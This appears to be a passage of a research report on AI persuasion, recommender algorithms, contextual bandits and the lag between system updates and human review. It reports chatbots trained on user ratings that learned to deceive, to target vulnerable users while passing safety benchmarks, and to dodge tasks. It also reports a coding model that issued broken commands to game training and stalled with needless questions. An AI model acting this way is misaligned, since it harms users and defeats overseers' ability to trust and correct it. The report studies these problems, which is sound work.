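Smaller studies disagree about whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so personalising from bad data can be worse than not personalising at all. By contrast, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to. The literature is young, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

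There is good reason to expect small gains from tailoring messages to individuals. Tailoring works only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes that assumption as disputed. If the best argument for a new railway line works equally well on a nurse and a builder, telling a chatbot which one it is talking to will not make it more persuasive.

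Still, these experiments test only part of what influence systems do. A platform may hold years of viewing or chat history, which it can use to choose whom to approach, when, and what to say. The blanket advert, for example, relied on its timing. So 0.4 points is a fair estimate of what a few personal details add to one political conversation, but weak evidence about the effect of behavioural targeting as a whole.

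### Signatures and donations

Chatbots can get people to act, which one might expect to be harder than changing their opinions on a survey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a real name and email address. Talking to the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

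Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, a chatbot's effect on people's attitudes was almost unrelated to its effect on whether they signed a petition, with a correlation of 0.05. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy approach was among the best of eight at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7. The attitude change came mostly from people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An overseer who tracked only opinions would miss much of this effect, because a system can get sympathisers to act without changing anyone's beliefs.

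In the fourth of the debater-and-canvasser experiments, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, increased them by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

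Both results involve small stakes. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away part of a pound they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether AI would do as well with large or repeated gifts, or with votes.

### What X's feed did to its users

Feeds are harder to study because outsiders can't easily change what a platform shows people. For several years the standard reference was a study of Facebook and Instagram that academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. They replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Many people took this as a sign that feed algorithms don't matter much politically.

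A newer experiment suggests that the Meta study addressed only half the question. In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to run a trial without the company's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the trial.

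Switching the algorithm on changed some political attitudes, but switching it off had no significant effect on them. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a shift that would take someone in the middle of the range past about 5 percent of the population. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change, although another experiment, which re-ranked X feeds from outside the platform, did affect that hostility.

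The algorithm showed users about 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations. It also led some users to follow conservative activists. Those users kept following the activists after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds stayed different too. This would explain why turning an algorithm off has so little effect, and why the Meta study found none.

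The explanation is uncertain. Only about a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose it may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects also seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, and X may have changed its algorithm since 2023, or even during the trial. The experiment can't show whether anyone at X wanted a political shift. The algorithm favoured posts that attracted far more likes and comments, so the shift could be a side effect of pursuing an objective such as engagement, as with the news app.

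### The case for doubting the laboratory

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can persuade people. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay for participants' attention in experiments, while campaigns have to spend money to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a dramatic one.

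There are other reasons for doubt. In real campaigns, as Vargiu and Nai note, people hear many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and outside a study many people would close the chat window. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. For *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read transcripts of a chatbot arguing with believers in conspiracy theories. The participants most invested in a theory often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive, which an average effect can hide.

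In November 2026, an experiment directly tested the sceptical case. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

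Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The stealth persuasion was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income, even though the researchers had picked the topic because it connects to jobs, money and AI. By the end, 40 percent still hadn't. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on everyone else was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

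This is the best evidence so far that laboratory results overstate what a chatbot can do to political views in everyday use, but it has limits. The researchers kept their chatbot discreet by allowing at most one mention per relevant session and filtering out some clumsy ones. They also created more opportunities by adding an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested topics to the home page, and the share of people who had seen an argument nearly doubled in three weeks. A company that owns the home page can do the same. Shopping also differs from politics, because someone who asks a chatbot which mattress to buy has already raised the subject.

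The donation result answers part of the sceptical case by showing that AI can change what people do with real money and can beat professionals at their own job. It doesn't show whether AI can get people's attention outside a study, because the researchers paid these participants too. Competition may limit AI's influence, since the efforts of two sides using the same AI in a campaign may cancel out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company behind the model could then decide which positions it will argue for.

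The sceptics have a stronger case on how long the effects last. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and about a third remained in the *Nature* study. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their experiments with debaters and canvassers. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the donation participants received another £1, about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

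A short-lived effect can be enough if the timing is right, because a donation, a vote or a signature still stands after the feeling behind it has gone. Influence systems are good at timing, and the effect of a campaign that reaches people on the morning of an election doesn't need to last much beyond that day.

### The effects that oversight has to plan for

The size of the effect depends on the situation. When someone willingly talks to a persuasive chatbot, an overseer should expect opinions to move by about 10 to 15 points that day, and perhaps 25 among opponents if the operator has tuned everything for persuasion. The share of people who take small actions, such as signing a petition, could rise by 10 to 25 percentage points. After several months, about 2 points of the shift in opinion may remain. The evidence suggests that influence people don't notice, in feeds or everyday chats, has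 an effect of 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations over a couple of months.

As Benn and Lazar point out, small chances add up. If three million referendum voters used the same assistant, the 1-percentage-point shift estimated in the stealth experiment would amount to 30,000 votes. The margin of error on that estimate ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true figure could be zero or more than 100,000.

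Effects of this size are also hard to detect. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is about 120 people per group for the open conversation about basic income, 1,100 for X's feed, and 13,600 for the stealth chatbot. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces these numbers, which helped Velez and colleagues manage with 2,566 people in their main comparison, but the margin of error around their estimate still reached zero. No reviewer could find an effect that small by reading conversations one at a time. A company with millions of users could run the necessary experiment on its own service, but Velez and colleagues had to build a chatbot and pay people to use it, and Gauthier and colleagues depended on a setting that X happened to offer.

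## How a system learns what works on whom

Companies routinely run A/B tests on their users, and an ordinary test finds the message that works best on average. An influence system can also learn which message works best on which people, and it can act on each result before anyone has read it.

### The contextual bandit

One common method for learning which messages work on whom is the contextual bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to find the best one while paying for every pull. In the contextual version, the gambler gets a clue before each pull, and the best machine may depend on the clue. In an influence system, the machines are messages and the clue is whatever the system has on record about the person.

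Suppose a pharmacy's app sells home blood tests and has two messages for them. The neutral one gives the price and lists what the test measures. The urgent one warns that serious illness is easy to miss and tells the customer to test tonight. Each time a customer opens the app, the software takes four steps:

1. It observes the customer by turning what the pharmacy knows into a list of numbers, x. One number might be how often the customer has looked up symptoms that week.
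2. It scores each message for this customer and shows the one with the highest score.
3. It records the reward, which here is 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else.
4. It updates its estimates for the message it showed. It learns nothing about the other message, because it can't see how the customer would have reacted to it.

A well-known scoring formula comes from *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010):

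score = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first part, θ·x, is the predicted reward. θ is a list of weights the software has learned for this message, and θ·x multiplies each fact about the customer by its weight and adds up the results. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. A is a running record of the people who have already seen the message, and the bonus is large when few of them resembled this customer. The builders choose α, which sets how much the bonus counts.

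The formula gets simpler if x records only whether a customer often searches for symptoms. If n people in a group have seen a message and c of them bought the test, the message's score for that group is:

score = c/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1)

Say α is 0.5. The neutral message has gone to 2,499 frequent searchers and 50 of them bought the test, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The urgent message has gone to only 24 and none of them bought the test, but it scores 0 + 0.10 = 0.10, so the software shows it to the next frequent searcher. If 6 percent of the group buy after seeing it, its score after 2,499 showings is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07, and most of its lead now comes from its sales record.

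Engineers call the early choice exploring and the later one exploiting. A system that only exploited might have dropped the urgent message after those 24 failures, even though a message with a true success rate of 6 percent fails 24 times in a row nearly a quarter of the time. A system that explores too much keeps showing people messages that probably work worse. Exploring also means some customers get a warning about serious illness mainly because the software has too little data on people like them.

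### The anxious tenth

Now suppose that a tenth of the pharmacy's customers are anxious about their health. The two messages convert customers at these rates:

| Customers | Share | Neutral message | Urgent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| Anxious people | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 2% | 1.5% |

Suppose a neutral message has a 2 percent response rate among both anxious people and everyone else, while an urgent message has a 6 percent rate among the anxious tenth of the audience and 1 percent among the rest. An A/B test would favor the neutral message, because the urgent one averages only 1.5 percent (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%). A contextual bandit would send the urgent message to the anxious tenth and the neutral one to everyone else, for an overall rate of 2.4 percent (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6%).

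Nobody at the pharmacy chose to target anxiety. The software doesn't need any record of who is anxious, because frequent symptom searches can stand in for it. (The sums assume that they pick out the anxious tenth exactly, which real data wouldn't.)

Among 100,000 customers, sales rise from 2,000 to 2,400. All 400 extra sales come from the 10,000 anxious customers, who now buy three times as many tests as before. A manager would see that sales have grown by a fifth and that the urgent message converts three times as well as the neutral one, which would suggest a good advert. Repeating the A/B test wouldn't show where the extra sales come from, since the urgent message would lose again. Someone would have to compare anxious customers with the rest, but the pharmacy has never measured anxiety.

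Even that comparison wouldn't show whether the system is doing harm. Some frequent searchers may really be ill, and a blunt warning could help them. The software records only purchases, so its calculations are the same whether the tenth are anxious or ill. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averages serves an "average user" who represents no real person well. Gârbacea therefore wants language models to adapt to individuals, but accepts that this creates a risk of manipulation.

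The pharmacy also has little reason to stop exploring, since it would lose few sales by continuing and could find out when customers change. If the software picked a message at random for 5 percent of customers, those customers would buy at an average rate of 1.75 percent, and the overall rate would fall from 2.4 percent to about 2.37 percent.

### From choosing messages to writing them

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) combined a bandit, which chooses from a list, with a language model, which can write something new for each person. The bandit picked the type of message to send, and the language model worded it for the recipient. People accepted these messages about as readily as ones a language model wrote alone, and the bandit's choices were easier to interpret and monitor.

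*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and Islambouli, 2026) compared five ways of producing daily exercise messages over four weeks. Participants rated the language models' messages much more helpful than templates, but adding a bandit algorithm made no difference to the ratings. Without a bandit, the language models relied heavily on a single motivational technique, which suggests that a language model won't try a range of techniques unless something makes it. The study had only 54 participants, and a message rated helpful doesn't necessarily get anyone to exercise.

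With enough data, a company can train the model that writes its messages on how people respond to them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this with AdLlama, a model that suggests rewordings of advertisers' text. The team started with past ads that differed only in their wording and marked the version with the higher click rate as better. It used these pairs to train a second model that scores ad text. It then trained AdLlama by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its output earns more reward. The reward was the score minus penalties for drifting too far from the original model and for length, because AdLlama otherwise tended to write overly long ads.

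In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated a set of curated ads. The advertisers produced about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from roughly 3.1 percent of views to 3.3 percent (p = 0.03). The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the increase from under 1 percent to about 13 percent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also made 18.5 percent more variations but did not create more ads.

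This evidence is unusually realistic because it comes from real ads shown to people using Facebook as they normally would. But the study compared the model with another AI model rather than with human copywriters, and everyone on the team was a current or former Meta employee. The team used clicks as a proxy for purchases because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

AdLlama learned from a single batch of old data, so it didn't adapt during the test, and advertisers had to select each variation before anyone saw it. It learned what gets clicks from Facebook users in general. Meta's separate ad-delivery system then favours the advertiser's best-performing variations. If that choice depends on the viewer, an advertiser could approve five harmless-looking variations without knowing that one goes mainly to anxious people.

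### A chatbot that singled out vulnerable users

The anxious tenth is a made-up example, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced much the same pattern in a laboratory in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots, mainly Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from 128,000 openings in four settings.

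| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
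| Politics | Asks a question that gives away an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In those runs, every simulated user could reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting as few as 2 percent of users do so. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the text didn't call anyone gullible, because it could tell the groups apart from other cues. As with the pharmacy, treating the two groups differently earned the highest reward.

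Standard safety tests mostly missed the change. On public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to discourage customers from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

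Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they chose settings in which they expected trouble. They argue that the danger is real as long as a small minority of people would reward harmful answers. This is plausible, at least for flattery, since OpenAI had to withdraw an update in 2025 that made ChatGPT too flattering. In their study, similar behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times as large, so it isn't limited to one model.

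Learning from feedback doesn't always lead to deception. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) analysed an adviser that learns by trial and error which messages earn it the highest payoff. When the adviser and the person it advises want the same thing, it learns to be informative even if it starts by sending messages at random. In their main example, stable outcomes achieve at least 98 percent of the benefit that full honesty could bring. When the adviser's interests differ from the person's, its messages keep changing, but in simulations both still do better than in any equilibrium of the standard economic model.

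The difference lies largely in what the listener knows. Calvano and colleagues assume a listener who knows the adviser's current strategy and discounts its exaggerations. The simulated travellers in Williams and colleagues' study can't see that the booking failed, and the pharmacy's customers don't know why they got the urgent message.

### When the system can change the person

A contextual bandit takes people as they come. Its calculations leave out the possibility that today's message will change the person who opens the app tomorrow. Full reinforcement learning includes it. At each step the system is in some state, and its action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. The system's aim is to maximise the expected value of this sum:

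r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, as with a bandit. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

If the state includes what a person wants, fears or believes, the system can increase its later rewards by changing those things, which is called induced preference change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender system can predict clicks more accurately either by improving its model or by making its user base easier to predict. It can do the latter by altering users' interests or driving some users away.

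The pharmacy example shows why a longer horizon matters. Showing the urgent message to a calm customer lowers the chance of a sale today from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose it also makes one calm customer in 20 lastingly anxious, which raises that customer's chance of buying on every later visit from 2 percent to 6 percent. Averaged over all the calm customers who saw the message, the gain is 0.2 percentage points per visit, which makes up for the initial loss after five more visits. With discounting and no limit on visits, showing the message raises the expected total score whenever 0.2 × γ/(1 − γ) is more than 1, which means any γ above about 0.83. A bandit would never show this message to a customer identified as calm, except to explore. A system with γ = 0.9 would show it to calm customers because making some of them anxious earns the highest score.

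Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a general version of this result for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back after switching. If the changed person yields more reward per step on average, the best strategy over a long enough horizon always involves changing them, because the extra reward from later steps eventually outweighs any reward lost in making the change.

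Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, a user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this change at −100, but once changed, he rates each further conspiracy item at +100. From the third step, the gains outweigh the initial loss. Bob ends up satisfied, which makes it hard to say whether his earlier or later judgment should count. The researchers compared eight ways of defining what such a system should maximise, and found that each either leaves room for unwanted influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful.

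*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two simulated recommenders, one that looked only one step ahead and one that used long-horizon reinforcement learning. The long-horizon recommender got more engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but its choices scored lower when judged by what users had originally wanted (−0.08 against 1.99). It had steered users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that this steering would increase engagement, the result shows how the mechanism works but not how common it is.

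In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat people's preferences as layers, from passing wants to lasting values, that change through interaction with AI. They argue that satisfying people's current preferences isn't enough, so developers should also judge a system by how it changes them.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines how well users can defend themselves against a system that maximises engagement. In one example, a listener wants calm music for work but lingers over a favourite singer's distracting songs. If those songs hold the listener for 30 minutes and the calm music for 10, the listener has to refuse the songs more than two times in three before the system has reason to stop offering them. Only people who look far enough ahead will find this worth the effort, and the system shapes the habits of the rest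 to suit its objective. An extra button for signalling disinterest would make the task much easier.

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), users click less whenever they notice that their opinions have drifted too far, which limits the drift. But if the recommendations and their friends' views are far enough from their initial opinions, their clicking falls towards zero, so they protect their opinions by almost entirely giving up on recommendations.

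### Are real systems too short-sighted?

Critics can fairly object that few deployed systems optimize far enough ahead to do any of this. *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommender systems as "greedy", meaning that they predict a user's immediate response, and says that moving an industrial system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. Whether someone comes back next month is also a poor training signal, because it arrives late and is hard to trace to any one recommendation. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and did not find significantly more harm than with horizons of one or two, apparently because the training became unstable. None of the experiments described here found a deployed system carrying out a months-long plan to change someone's tastes.

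But a system can change people without any such plan. Targeting the anxious tenth takes no foresight, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate users while looking only one or two steps ahead. In the 2022 simulation, the short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. A short horizon can even make matters worse, because a system that counts only today's clicks will choose clickbait even though it reduces trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

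Field evidence supports this. In the X experiment, after the algorithm was switched off, users kept following the activists it had led them to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary content-moderation campaign, which was meant to promote a social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The recommender could not distinguish responses to the campaign from lasting interests.

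Keeping a system short-sighted is also harder than it looks. Krueger and colleagues gave simple learning programs a game in which a cooperative move loses half a point now and earns a full point on the next turn. Programs that counted only the current turn almost never cooperated, as intended. The researchers then ran many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs then learned to cooperate, although each still counted only the current turn, because selection favoured copies whose earlier cooperation had raised their scores.

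Krueger and colleagues tested the same kind of selection in a toy model of a news recommender. It raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. They designed the model so that recommendations alter interests, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real news apps. But a company that tests several rankers and keeps the one with the best monthly retention is running a similar selection process, even if each ranker only predicts the next click.

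Deployed systems are also starting to optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, July 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, now optimises for users' long-term return. Its ideal objective is a discounted sum like the one above, in which the reward is whether the user comes back. Because that signal is sparse, the team looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts whether users will return.

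Wang and colleagues studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving images and following chains of related ones, which the team calls a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors of this change. Pinterest now rewards its ranking systems for leading people into this kind of activity, with less credit for actions later in the visit, and penalises them when people open an image and leave it within about a second. The method runs in the home feed, related images, search and notifications, and the team reports that it increased engagement and retention in live tests.

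This is some way from planning to change what people want. Pinterest's rankers use signals from a single visit, and the link between those signals and later return is a correlation. Ranking for later return may also suit users better, because skimming many topics lightly was a poor sign after the team controlled for how much people had seen, much as in the clickbait example. But the target is still whether people come back, and a system could raise that figure by serving their interests or by changing them. Gains in engagement and retention don't show which happened, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative preference change happens in practice.

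## The gap between the speed of adaptation and the speed of review

If the pharmacy's manager wondered who was buying the extra blood tests, finding out would take a while, and the software would keep learning in the meantime. Review lag is the time between a change in a system's behaviour and a human verdict on that change. In that time, someone has to notice the change, gather evidence and decide whether it is acceptable, and correcting the system then takes more time.

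| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| A chatbot replies, or a feed loads | Seconds or less |
| A company updates a model | Usually hours to weeks; minutes for parts of some rankers |
| An outside auditor reports | Once a year for the largest platforms, under the EU's Digital Services Act |
| A regulator or court decides a case | Often years; the EU took 991 days from opening its TikTok case to a finding on the app's feed |

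A model that updates every hour would go through nearly 24,000 versions in 991 days.

### How often the models change

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps learning from clicks and likes after its release. Most of the model consists of embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for each user and each item. The system sends changed entries to the live service at intervals of minutes. Once a day, it updates the rest of the model, a neural network that all the predictions share. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 10 percent of the embedding numbers in a ByteDance production system changed within ten minutes. Many of those changes presumably just record that somebody liked a video, so not all of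 them are new behaviour that a reviewer would care about.

Other systems update more slowly. *TWICE* (2026) describes a model that predicts purchases after ad clicks and updates every hour. The click-prediction model in *X-split Argus* (2026) updates daily, and its newest data is one to two days old when it makes predictions.

The streaming service Tubi also retrains its ranking model every day, according to *TubiFM* (2026). Before adopting the model for search, Tubi tested it on millions of viewers for a week. The retraining continued during the test, so the model at the end of the week was not quite the same as the one at the start. Tubi had therefore tested a design and a training routine, but not each model that the routine would go on to produce.

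Language models have tended to change less often. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in its first year. But a company can retrain a language model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Automated tests check each version first. For its code-completion model, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. These models write code, but a company could use the same method to train an influence system, with purchases or changes of opinion as the reward.

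A feed can also change while its model stays the same, because the model is ranking new material. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's feed was less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier.

### What a thousand reviewers can find

Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and the company employs 1,000 reviewers. Each reads one conversation every three minutes, or 160 in an eight-hour day. Together they read 160,000, which is 1.6 percent of the total. Reading all 10 million would take 62,500 reviewers.

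Low coverage is less of a problem than it looks, because a random sample can be useful even if it is a tiny share of the whole. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the chance that a random sample of 30,000 contains at least one example is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires a sample of about 3/p conversations, where p is the fraction of conversations with the fault. The 1,000 reviewers could read 30,000 conversations in an hour and a half.

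If the reviewers find no case of the fault in their sample of 30,000 conversations, they can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000, but that could still mean almost 1,000 bad conversations a day.

The reviewers also have to take a new sample after every update. They have time for about five samples a day, each of 30,000 conversations, which is just enough for a model that changes every five hours. A model that changes every hour would need 4,500 reviewers. If it changed every minute, each version would have fewer than 7,000 conversations, too few to fill a sample. The reviewers could combine conversations from several versions, but only by assuming that a fault in one version carries over to the next.

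Faults that affect small groups are harder to find. If a fault appears in 1 percent of conversations with a group that makes up 0.1 percent of users, and its members chat as much as everyone else, the fault affects 1 in 100,000 conversations overall. The random sample then has to grow to 300,000, which is nearly two days' work for the whole team. If the company can identify the group, 300 of the group's conversations are enough. But the company may have no record of the trait that defines the group, as at the pharmacy.

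The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they catch only one case in ten, they need to read ten times as many conversations. Some faults don't show up in any single conversation. The pharmacy's urgent message might look acceptable on its own, and a reviewer could read thousands of copies without learning that most of them went to anxious people.

### The argument that oversight cannot keep pace

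The worry that control comes too late is older than automated persuasion systems. In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. Once they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Legal scholars use a related term, the pacing problem, for law that falls behind the technology it governs. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* applies the term to AI and adds that even developers are very unsure about its future risks and uses.

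Applied to influence systems, the argument goes like this:

1. The systems change what they show or write within seconds, and the models behind them change within minutes to weeks.
2. People usually need longer than that to reach a verdict on a change.
3. By the time the verdict arrives, the system has changed again, so the verdict is of little use.
4. To oversee a system, people must be able to judge its individual decisions about as fast as it makes them.
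5. People therefore cannot oversee influence systems.

The first premise is broadly true, though many of the changes are trivial. The second is true of auditors and courts but less true of a company's own staff, who can reach a verdict before a release if the company is willing to wait.

The third premise does not account for faults that persist from one version to the next. As long as the pharmacy's software counts only purchases, each new version will probably keep sending the urgent message to anxious customers. An auditor who discovered this after a year would be describing a version that no longer runs, but the finding would still apply to the current one. The delay is harmful because, during that year, anxious customers would be buying tests they may not need.

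The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. People can govern a system's objective, its data and the limits on what it may do, all of which change far less often than its output. The three health officials in the vaccination example can't read messages to 400,000 residents every hour. But they could decide in advance that the system will measure success only by booked appointments, that it may not use medical records, and that every factual claim must come from a list a doctor has approved. They might need to review those rules a few times a year.

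Composer offers some evidence that this approach can work on a fast system. Jackson and colleagues describe two faults that emerged as the model learned from users. When it was likely to fail at a task, it deliberately issued a broken command, because the training process discarded such examples instead of penalising them. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff caught the second fault when monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling. They fixed both faults by changing how the training process handled rewards, so they didn't have to judge each response.

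This is the company's own account, and the second fault was easy to catch because it reduced a figure Cursor was already watching and made the product worse. But manipulation may raise the figure a company watches, as the urgent message raises the pharmacy's sales. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This argument is more convincing for code, which either works or doesn't, than for flattery.

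Governing the objective also requires some idea of its effects, which the pharmacy lacked. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma again. Officials who set rules that change slowly still need to see results for each group, and measuring those can take weeks.

The fourth premise is right for some harms. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person to act, the damage may be done within minutes, and giving the system a better objective next quarter will not undo it. Protection has to operate during the conversation, which in practice means automated monitors that people set up and check.

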